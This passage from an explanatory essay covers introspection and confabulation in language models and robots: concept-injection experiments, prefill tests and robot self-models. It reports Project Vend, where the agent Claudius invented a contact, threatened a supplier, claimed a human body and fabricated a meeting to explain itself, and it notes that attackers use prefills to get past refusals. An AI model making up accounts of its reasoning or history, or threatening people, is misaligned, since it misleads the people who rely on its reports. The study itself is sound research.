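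The models gave these ratings after writing out their reasoning, so a model could have estimated its confidence from that text. Having written "I do not have specific knowledge", for example, it would be likely to give a low rating. A rating inferred this way would be useful to a reader, but it would not be introspection. Asking for the rating before the reasoning would help to distinguish introspection from inference based on the text.

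### Whether people do any better

Šekrst argues that people's accounts of themselves are also partial, reconstructed after the fact and often confabulated. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that the brain produces its account of what it is doing as part of that same activity, without privileged access to its own workings. The standard evidence comes from split-brain patients.

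People misreport their reasons too, but that does not make a model's explanations any more reliable. It does not help a doctor find out whether a model based a diagnosis on the scan or on a hint in the referral letter. It is a better defence against the claim that models lack an ability that people have. Most adults cannot say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15, because the answer just comes to mind. Someone who saw at a glance that 36 and 59 make 95 might well describe carrying the 1 if asked how they did it.

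However, people explain some things better than others. A child who learns to carry is told the steps and then follows them, so the method and the description come from the same lesson. Haiku seems to have learned the two separately. A model comes closest to the child's case when it writes out its reasoning and then uses it. Šekrst cites a method by Tutek and colleagues that removes the information in a reasoning step from the model itself and checks whether the answer changes. Only some of the steps turned out to matter. Šekrst also cites Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, who found that answers depended more on the written reasoning when a problem required more computation. A model's account of a long calculation may therefore deserve more trust than its account of a two-digit sum, provided that it wrote the account before answering and used it.

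How harshly to judge Haiku also depends on what we require of an explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* argues that a model's explanations are not really explanations because they don't reflect the mechanical process behind its output, and proposes calling them "exoplanations". By that standard people cannot explain themselves either, since they don't report how their neurons fire. Barez and colleagues use a less demanding standard, counting an explanation as faithful if it identifies the important causes and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even in simplified form.

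Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can easily meet that standard. Barez and colleagues seem too generous when they treat Haiku's account as incomplete, rather than false, for leaving out the memorised shortcuts. The account included 6 + 9, which is close to one of those shortcuts, but it also included a carry, which was not among the causes if the tracing is right.

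## Planted concepts and the reports models give of them

When Haiku claimed to have carried the 1, researchers could trace how it did the sum but not where the claim came from. A model's report is easier to check if researchers control the internal state from the start. They can add a known pattern to the activations, ask the model what it notices, and compare the answer with what they added. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this technique, called concept injection, on nine Claude models.

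### Adding a concept to the activations

A language model processes each word through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a long list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it to the next. To find the pattern of numbers for "bread", Lindsey entered "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's numbers just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average numbers for the same request about other words, which removed whatever the requests had in common. The resulting list of numbers, called a vector, represents bread at that layer, though it may carry other meanings too.

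Next, researchers run the model on an unrelated prompt and add the vector while it processes the text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write this as

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,v_c$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $v_c$ is the vector for concept $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the model starts talking about bread whatever the question was.

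In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The text was the same with and without an injection, but the model's internal state differed, so the model could answer reliably only if that difference affected its reply. In Shkolnikov's number game, by contrast, identical text meant an identical internal state, so the model had no secret to report.

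### What Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing and naming the planted concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used a suitable strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a planted concept before naming it, so the model could not have inferred this from reading its own reply. In 100 trials without a planted concept, the production models never claimed to detect one.

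Opus 4.1 missed weak injections, and strong ones dominated its replies. After a strong injection of "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In other trials it denied noticing anything but mentioned the concept anyway, as in "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Its detection also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left that out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

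Even the successful reports contained claims that nobody could check. After researchers injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The experiment supports the model's claim to have detected something and its choice of word, but Lindsey warns that the rest of the report may be confabulated.

He sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

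| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A false account of how the model did a sum |
| Grounding | A different state would have produced a different description | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
| Internality | The state does not affect the report through text the model has already written | Noticing an obsession by rereading one's own sentences |
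| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words | Starting with "I am thinking about" and then giving in to a push to say "love" |

Concept injection gives good evidence on the first three, but Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Injecting the concept "bread" may make a model more likely to say "bread", but that alone would not make it answer "yes" when asked whether a thought was injected. A correct "yes" therefore suggests that the model has done some further processing.

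### Disowning a word and then defending it

Lindsey's most revealing experiment used a prefill, which is text that someone else places in a model's reply as though the model had written it. Lindsey never told the model to look for an injection. Attackers use prefills to make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to resist this, so Claude models are fairly good at noticing words that do not sound like their own.

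Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model typically called it an accident, which was correct.

He then repeated the trial, but added the vector for bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. The conversation looked the same, but Opus 4.1 was now much more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it explained why the word had come to mind.

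A model could recognise a prefill from the written words alone, because "bread" would be a strange response. It could also use what it had already computed, since a network predicts its next word before anyone fills one in, and the activations from that prediction remain available later in the conversation. If Opus 4.1 had used only the written words, its answer would have been the same in both versions of the trial. Its answer changed, which suggests that it was using its earlier activations.

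Two controls make other explanations less likely. In some trials, Lindsey planted an unrelated concept to check that the disturbance alone did not make the model accept the word. In others, he planted the concept of bread after the prefill, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, and this did not reduce its denials. The concept therefore had to be active before the word appeared, not just when the model answered.

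The two ways of recognising a prefill are hard to separate. A model that reconsiders what it would have said has to return to the sentence, and the stored activations for that sentence now include the planted concept of bread. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between rereading the raw words and looking up a finished intention. Any of these would involve a real check on internal states if it used information that the text did not contain.

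The check is also easy to fool, because it compares the word in the reply with the model's earlier activations but does not detect how either got there. Lindsey had planted both, so they matched and the word looked intended. The model's claim to have meant the word is grounded, because it changed when the internal state changed, but false, because Lindsey wrote the word. One could partly defend the claim, since the planted vector may have made "bread" the word the model would have said anyway.

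The explanation is harder to defend. The concept of bread was active because a researcher had added a vector, which the model had no way of knowing. It had a word, an earlier state that matched it, and a sentence to connect them to, so it made up a connection. The split-brain patient was in a similar position when he saw his left hand pointing to a shovel. This is among the clearest machine examples of confabulation because the real cause is known.

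The model did not always stand by its explanation. In the bread example, Opus 4.1 offered a reason, acknowledged that it was bizarre, and backed away from it. In another example, it gave a more plausible reason with confidence. Lindsey's score, based on 50 pairs of sentences and words, measured how often the model called the word an accident. Replies that claimed the word and then backed down did not count as calling it an accident, so the score overstates how often the model stuck to its claim. The score also does not measure how often the model invented a reason.

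A prefill falsifies the record, as did the wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues inserted and the swapped photographs. Opus 4.1 usually rejected the false record when nobody had altered its activations, while many people accepted the wrong photograph. But a random word is much easier to reject than a face about as attractive as the one you chose. A fairer comparison would use a prefill that the model might easily have said.

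Researchers could also test whether the model invented its reasons. If the model's explanation was that "bread" came to mind because the sentence mentioned a kitchen, they could replace the kitchen with a garage and plant the same vector. If its output still claimed the word as its own but gave a new reason, the kitchen was probably not the cause.

The best layer for this experiment was slightly over halfway through the network, and the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign that Claude uses different mechanisms for different tasks, and he thinks a set of narrow mechanisms is the simplest explanation of his results. His experiments give no evidence that Claude also has a more general ability to inspect itself, though it might. A model that can recognise a prefill may therefore be no better at explaining how it adds two numbers.

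### Guessing "apple"

Lindsey required the model to notice an injection and name the concept, but a model might do only one of these. Lederman and Mahowald measured them separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, detection varied by layer and peaked at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. Correct naming peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

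The wrong guesses had little to do with the planted concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. When Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen only to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may have fallen back on its default word. Llama had no such preference, and why it often guessed "apple" remains unexplained.

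These guesses resemble provoked confabulation. The model had detected a change but apparently could not identify it. When asked what the change was, it answered with the sort of word that comes easily instead of saying that it could not tell.

Some of the correct answers may not have come from introspection either. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but with injections at later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. For injections at one layer, the wrong guess "apple" appeared about 12 words into the reply and the right concept about 43 words in. The model probably first claims to have noticed something, and the continuing injection then leads it to produce the right word. Lindsey similarly said of his own results that noticing the injection was the interesting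 part and that naming the concept was not surprising.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with a made-up explanation. The comparison fits Qwen's guesses, but the shoppers denied that position had influenced them at all, whereas Qwen correctly reported an influence and misidentified it.

Qwen also answered yes to some questions when it should have answered no. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Even in a setting that passed this test, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than either of these, so the effect remains, but some of its yes answers probably had nothing to do with detection.

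### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may also carry information about an injection that its reply does not reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking the model about the injection, so any effect had to come from stored activations. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document that explained how a network can draw on its earlier computations and included Lindsey's abstract, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

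They then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar late suppression in their two models.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one had been planted. Reading the answer at layer 62, they recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". The answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, for perfect identification.

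This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models do not know what was planted, but the tasks differ, and picking a concept from a list is usually easier than naming it without help. The identifications also came from an intermediate layer, not from the model's reply. Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept's effects can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Identification was best with a prompt under which the model could not tell injected trials from normal ones. It could apparently carry information about which concept was planted without detecting that anything had been planted, whereas a model that guesses "apple" detects that something was planted but not what it was.

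The document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it did not simply unlock an ability that all models share. For the smaller Qwen model, meaningless filler text worked best with a vaguer question that asked only whether some concept seemed salient. A model might answer that question correctly just because the planted concept is prominent, without detecting that anyone had altered its state.

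In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), offer a possible explanation for the suppression. In Gemma 3 27B, they found "gate" features that make the model answer no by default, and "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers that respond to the injection and turn the gates off. Naming the concept depended largely on other features in later layers, which supports the separation between detection and naming. Detection rates still varied by concept, with the model detecting 242 of the 500 planted concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

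A low false alarm rate may come partly from a learned habit of denying inner states, as well as from any accurate monitoring. Before Gemma's later training, it claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its reports did not distinguish the two. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell them apart first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern associated with refusing requests from the finished Gemma model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

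### Correct reports that bypass the state

Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The description is accurate, and the training caused it, but the training may have taught the model the behavior and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term causal bypassing for cases where an intervention produces a correct report without acting through the state the report describes. The problem could also affect the experiment they both worked on, in which models reported their trained preferences about flats.

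Morris and Plunkett consider concept injection the only test they know of that effectively rules this out. It involves no training, so the model has no chance to learn a matching description. However, an injected vector might push the model directly towards answering "yes". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

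In a more demanding test, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. If detection came from a single push towards "yes", the opposite injection should push towards "no", so Gemma should detect at most one of the two. It detected both for 23.3% of the pairs. They also found one direction that explained a substantial part of the variation in detection, so a single push may explain some of the detection but not all of it.

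In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model for that word's label, or "none" if it detected no change. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this format makes it unlikely that the concept itself biases the model toward the right answer, since a vector for bread, for example, gives it no obvious reason to prefer one label to another. Three fairly small models gave the right label in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the labels. These rates are for concepts the models had done well on in earlier tests. When nothing was planted, the models correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials, so false alarms were much more common than in Claude.

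Zou and colleagues traced the answers to particular attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention. A group of "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" affected which word it picked. When the researchers pointed the router heads at a different word, that word's label became the most common answer. As with the prefill, manipulating the mechanism behind correct reports could produce false ones.

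Even if a report depends on the altered state, the model may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" were always true together. They added a "gaslight" condition, which used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without altering its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test the Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

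Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations. A simple alarm that goes off when activations exceed a threshold could detect injections without doing this. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, does not go through the model's own text, and is not just a direct translation of the change into words.

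This dispute is partly about how much "introspection" should require, but the gaslight result matters under either definition. If a model attributes a thought to an injection when the prompt suggested the thought, its account of the thought's origin is false, even if it was right that something was unusual.

### Seeing what someone planted

Confusing the source of a thought is a failure of reality monitoring. Lindsey tested a simple version with text by planting a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. Opus 4.1 could often name the planted word when asked what it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence correctly. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of six vision-language models. Each model received a picture and reported what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

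Only Gemma 3 27B reliably identified the planted concepts. When shown a plain grey picture, it named the concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. When the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts, Gemma gave the planted word only 3.3% of the time, so the planted vector was not simply pushing the word into its answer.

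The source it reported depended on where the researchers planted the concept. The table gives results for the grey picture:

| Where the researchers added a pattern | Claimed to see the concept | Reported an injection | Named it only as a thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| While Gemma wrote its answer | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Inside the network that processes pictures | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Where the language model takes in the picture | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
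| The same place, but a strong random pattern | 0% | 46.0% | – |

The rows also differ in strength and layer, and the picture rows used vectors made from pictures, so location alone may not explain the results. In the last two rows, Gemma could report that something was wrong when the researchers added meaningless noise to its picture input, but when they added the pattern for a recognisable object, it often just said that it saw the object.

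Doubling the strength of the concept planted during the answer did not make its source clearer, and Gemma reported seeing the concept in 51% of trials. When a real picture showed some other object, the rate at which Gemma correctly identified the planted concept as a thought fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Removing the prompt's statement that an injected thought was separate from the image also made the source harder to identify, and Gemma reported seeing the concept in 65% of trials.

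With a reworded prompt, Gemma also made the opposite error, reporting an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures when nobody had planted one. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture's subject, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

The researchers then asked Gemma to caption 108 real photographs, without mentioning thoughts. With a concept planted in the picture input, 87% of the captions mentioned an object that was not there, such as pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Without a planted concept, none did. This is one possible way a model could come to describe things it never saw, as in a mirage, but nobody has shown that it happens without an intervention. When asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma wrongly said yes no more than 19% of the time, and planting an unrelated concept had much the same effect.

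## A robot that rebuilds its model of its body after damage

Researchers have to infer what a language model represents about itself from its activations and replies. Some robots are easier to study because their self-model is a simulation of the body, which a person can compare with the real machine. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that worked out a model of its own shape and revised the model after losing part of a leg.

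The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. Its program specified eight limbs but not how they were connected, so a chain and a branching tree were both possible at first. The robot had to infer its shape from how its movements tilted its body.

### Testing one body against another

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, divide the method into two stages. The robot first builds a simulation of itself, and then a program searches that simulation for a way to walk. The first stage is a loop:

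1. The robot moves its joints, at random the first time, and records the resulting tilt.
2. The program builds 15 candidate bodies that fit the recordings so far as well as possible.
3. It tries possible movements on all the candidates in simulation and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new recording.

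After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches for a gait that moves the simulated body forward. The real robot then performs that gait. Earlier robots that recovered by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of tests.

The third step saves time because a movement on which all the candidates agree cannot tell them apart. Suppose that a robot, seen from the front, stands on two legs 20 cm apart. One candidate body has two 10 cm legs, and the other has a right leg of only 5 cm. Simple trigonometry gives the tilt that each predicts:

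| Movement | Intact body | Short-legged body | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on the belly with both legs raised | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Stand with both legs splayed 60° outwards | 0° | 4° | 4° |
| Stand with both legs straight down | 0° | 14° | 14° |

The program picks the last movement. If the sensor then reads 13°, the prediction for the intact body is off by 13° and the one for the short-legged body by only 1°, so the program can discard the intact body. If the robot had splayed its legs instead, a reading of 2° would not have distinguished the two bodies. The real program also adjusted its candidates to fit each new recording.

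### How well it worked

Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two others that used the same number of movements and about as much computing. One made 16 random movements and then built its models from all the recordings at once. The other alternated between moving and modelling, but every movement was random. The researchers ran each method 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after the lower part of one leg had come off.

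| | Random movements, modelled at the end | Random movements, modelled along the way | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct body plan before damage | 7 of 30 runs | 8 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| Average error in the broken leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With only 30 runs each, the difference between 13 and 8 correct body plans could easily be due to chance. The result for the broken leg is much stronger, because the errors under the full method were smaller and more consistent. An error of 2.17 cm is still large for a leg that was 9.7 cm long after the damage.

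The task after the damage was also easier in one way, because the program started from the best earlier model and could change only the sizes of the limbs, not how they were connected. This restriction suited a leg that had lost its lower part. If a motor had seized up instead, changing the limb sizes might not have produced an accurate model.

The robot also had no blueprint to check its models against. The candidate models tended to be less accurate in runs where they disagreed more, so the researchers used the amount of disagreement to choose which run's model would control the robot. But the correlation was only 0.425, so 15 candidate models could agree and still be wrong about the robot's body.

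Thirty gaits planned with the chosen model generally moved the real robot forward, though not exactly as far as predicted, while 30 random movement patterns generally did not. After the leg broke, a gait planned with a revised model got the robot moving forward again.

### Self-models learned from cameras

Lipson's group, later at Columbia University, replaced the simulation with neural networks that learn a robot's shape from images. For *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used five depth cameras to film a robot arm moving at random. The network learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any set of joint angles.

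No self-model is perfect, so some error is normal even in an intact robot. The researchers therefore looked for an increase in error, which one can write as

$$\text{gap}=E_{\text{now}}-E_{\text{before}}$$

Here $E_{\text{now}}$ is the difference between the predicted body and the body the cameras record now, and $E_{\text{before}}$ is the difference between the same prediction and the undamaged body at the same joint angles.

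They then disconnected a motor's data cable, which left its joint stuck at 90°. The gap appeared, and the program searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images. The inferred angle for the disconnected motor stayed near 90° whatever the command, which identified the fault. In another test, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. This time the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program diagnosed a change in the arm's shape. Retraining the self-model with 50 new examples took about eight minutes and made it match the body again.

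In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson trained a robot arm's model of its body using only ordinary colour images from a single camera. When they fitted the arm with a bent part to imitate overload damage, the predicted images no longer matched the real ones. Further training on images of the bent arm reduced the mismatch. The conditions were easier than in most workplaces, because they had painted the arm black and blue and placed it against a plain background.

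*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes what happened when a damaged robot kept its old self-model. The robot had four legs, 12 motors and a camera pointed at the ground. At each step, its self-model predicted where each of 100 possible commands would take it, and the robot carried out the best one. The researchers replaced its right hind leg with a shortened one but left the self-model unchanged. The robot then veered to the right when it was supposed to walk forward, because the program was still choosing movements suited to four full-length legs.

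A second network estimated the robot's actual motion from the camera images, and the gap between predicted and actual motion could trigger an alarm. The robot then moved at random for about half an hour and collected 7,000 steps of new data. After retraining on this data, it could walk forward again.

A gap can appear even when the body has not changed. A slippery floor can make a robot move differently from the prediction, and a fault in the second network could produce a gap when the robot had moved exactly as predicted. Repeating the movement on another surface would help distinguish these causes. Still, the gap may be the only warning that the body has changed. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that worn motors, drifting sensors or a replaced hand can all change a robot's body without any explicit signal.

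### A soft wrist that someone cut, burned and glued

Repairs can also make a self-model wrong. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a flexible robot wrist from six springy plastic cylinders. When they cut five such cylinders and glued them back together, three ended up stiffer than when new and two softer. A wrist that kept using its original self-model after such a repair would misjudge the forces on it.

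The self-model estimates those forces from the wrist's position. It combines 30 versions, each representing a different pattern of damage, and adapts by changing their weights. Bongard's program, by contrast, kept only its best candidate for walking. The combined model can predict forces well without identifying which part of the plastic broke.

The researchers tested the wrist on an arm that had to slide along a curved surface, guided only by the wrist's force estimates. Before the damage, it stayed in contact for 85% of the path. With one cylinder burned, another cut and the old self-model still in use, it touched the surface only briefly and failed before the end. After the self-model adapted, contact returned to 85%, averaged over three attempts. The adaptation used a minute of data and a few seconds of computing, but it needed an outside sensor to supply the correct forces. (A known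 weight could also serve as a reference.)

### Walking again without a new self-model

A robot can regain a skill without correcting its self-model. Koos and his colleagues criticise Bongard's method for spending time on parts of the body that may not matter for the task, and for revising the whole self-model even when the damage may be temporary. Their six-legged robot keeps the model of its intact body. It tries some gaits, records which ones the model predicts badly, and learns to avoid gaits like those. If a broken leg makes some gaits unreliable, the robot ends up using others that hardly involve that leg.

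Koos and colleagues report that this took 25 tests and about 20 minutes, and that it consistently produced much better results than Bongard's method on their robot. This matters for how recovery is defined, because the robot walks well again even though its self-model still represents the broken leg as healthy. The robot has learned where not to rely on that model.

Some newer work also focuses on restoring function. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes a method that picks a promising gait and tries it briefly on the damaged robot. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) disables a fifth of a simulated soft robot's actuators, the parts that move it, and treats the damage as known, so the robot doesn't have to diagnose it. Good results on such tests are weak evidence that a robot can detect what has happened to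 its body.

### Another body in the self-model

A self-model can also go wrong while the body is intact. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a humanoid robot to find itself in scenes that also contained a person or an identical robot. It learned to identify which visible body matched its joint angles, and was right more than 99.5% of the time. The researchers then used these identifications to train a three-dimensional self-model.

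To see how much this depended on correct choices, the researchers deliberately swapped some of the "self" and "other" labels. With every label correct, the overlap between the predicted and actual bodies scored 0.902, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell to 0.770 with 80% of the labels correct and to 0.107 with 50%. Even mild errors produced what they call "ghost occupancy", in which the self-model included some of the space around the other body. A robot using such a model to avoid collisions would presumably steer around obstacles that were nowhere near it.

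### Disruption without an explanation

Self-model disruption can be measured in these robots. A disrupted self-model wrongly predicts the results of the robot's own actions, and those predictions affect what the robot does next. The robot that veered right meets both conditions. A self-model recovers when its predictions match the results again, which is different from the robot learning to compensate for the damage without correcting the model.

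The size of the gap depends on what the robot does. In the example with two candidate bodies, a robot lying on its belly would tilt exactly as predicted despite its short leg. A small gap is therefore good evidence of an accurate self-model only if the robot has tried movements that could have revealed an error.

A robot that keeps using its old model after damage resembles a patient who denies being paralysed, since both rely on a model of a body they no longer have. But the robot veers to the right and produces no explanation for it, so its self-model has failed without confabulation.

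Giving a robot language would not necessarily make it confabulate. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), a simulated vehicle uses a written description of damage, such as a punctured tyre, to adjust its model of how it moves. The description is accurate because it comes from the simulator's record of the vehicle's condition. A false description might give the vehicle a wrong self-model, but the vehicle would not have invented anything.

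The robot arm with the disconnected motor comes closer to giving an account of itself, since its program can produce a diagnosis such as "the second joint motor is broken". That report is grounded, because a fault in a different motor should produce a different diagnosis. However, the program assumes that either a motor has failed or the arm's shape has changed, and the researchers left cases where both happen at once for future work. If someone disconnected a motor and attached a stick at the same time, the search for matching joint angles might identify a working motor as broken. The robot would then have a false explanation for a real change in its body, because the true one was not among its options.

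## A shopkeeping agent that took itself for a person

Like the damaged robots, a language model running a small office shop in spring 2025 acted on a wrong self-model. It claimed to have a human body and, unlike the robots, later invented a story to explain why it had made that claim. Anthropic's report *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the episode.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices and answered customers over Slack, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. Claudius also had tools for saving notes and reading them later, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into the model's context.

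### From Sarah to the blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television series The Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

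The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

After Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day, its notes recorded a meeting in which Anthropic security had supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave the employees this explanation, went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be a person.

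### The false identity and the story that ended it

The false identity and the April Fool's story are different kinds of failure. The false identity fits the definition of a disrupted self-model because Claudius had wrong information about its body and abilities, which led it to promise deliveries it could not make.

The meeting with security is a confabulation about the past. It filled a gap, because Claudius had no record of why it had claimed to be a person. In Moscovitch's terms it is a secondary confabulation, like HW's story about adopting his children, which let him keep his false belief about the marriage. Claudius's story instead let it drop its false belief and blame somebody else for it.

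Sarah and the visit to Evergreen Terrace were also invented, and both came before the blazer. The visit belongs in both categories because it is a false memory of something only someone with a body could do.

Once the meeting was in Claudius's notes, Claudius could describe it simply by reading them. Its explanation to the employees may therefore have been an accurate report of a false record. Claudius may have invented the meeting earlier, when it wrote the note. An employee reading the Slack messages could not have told whether Claudius was repeating its notes or making up the explanation as it replied.

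Claudius's recovery was also odd, because it returned to the right identity for a mistaken reason. The six-legged robot likewise walked well again without correcting its self-model. In both cases, normal behaviour is poor evidence that the system has worked out what went wrong.

### What Claudius had been told

The instructions described Claudius as "a digital agent" and included the fact that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it at an hourly rate. Claudius should have been able to read this correct information at any time, unlike o3, whose earlier reasoning OpenAI's software had deleted. But the same instructions also made Claudius the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", details that would suit a human better.

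Claudius had been misled about parts of its setup. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling it. The email tool could not send real emails, and Claudius was talking to people through Slack, not email as it had been told. Anthropic says that Claudius discovered some of this. Finding one false statement in its instructions would have given Claudius some reason to doubt the others, including the statement that it was digital. The idea that this led to the episode is speculation, and it would not explain why Claudius said it would wear a tie.

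Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It also declines to generalise from one example, which seems right. Nobody has reproduced the episode, and the account comes from the company that made the model.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the shop's second phase, mentions the identity crisis only as part of the first phase and doesn't describe it happening again. By then Anthropic had switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewritten its instructions and given it better tools. If one of these changes fixed the problem, the report doesn't show which.

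The newer agents also behaved strangely at times. Claudius and a second agent, its chief executive, sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". During a vote on the second agent's name, a staff member misled Claudius about the votes, and Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive. Neither incident involved a claim to have a body.

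### Why a human

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a reason why the false identity was human. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Since many of those characters are people, the model sometimes simulates the Assistant as though it were literally a person. Their examples include the blazer and o3's claims about its laptop.

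This explains the content of the error better than its timing. Claudius had the same training the week before, when it sold drinks without claiming to wear clothes. Something in the notes or the conversation must have made it more likely to play a human character. Researchers would need a way to measure which character a model is playing to find out what that was.

### A direction between the assistant and other characters

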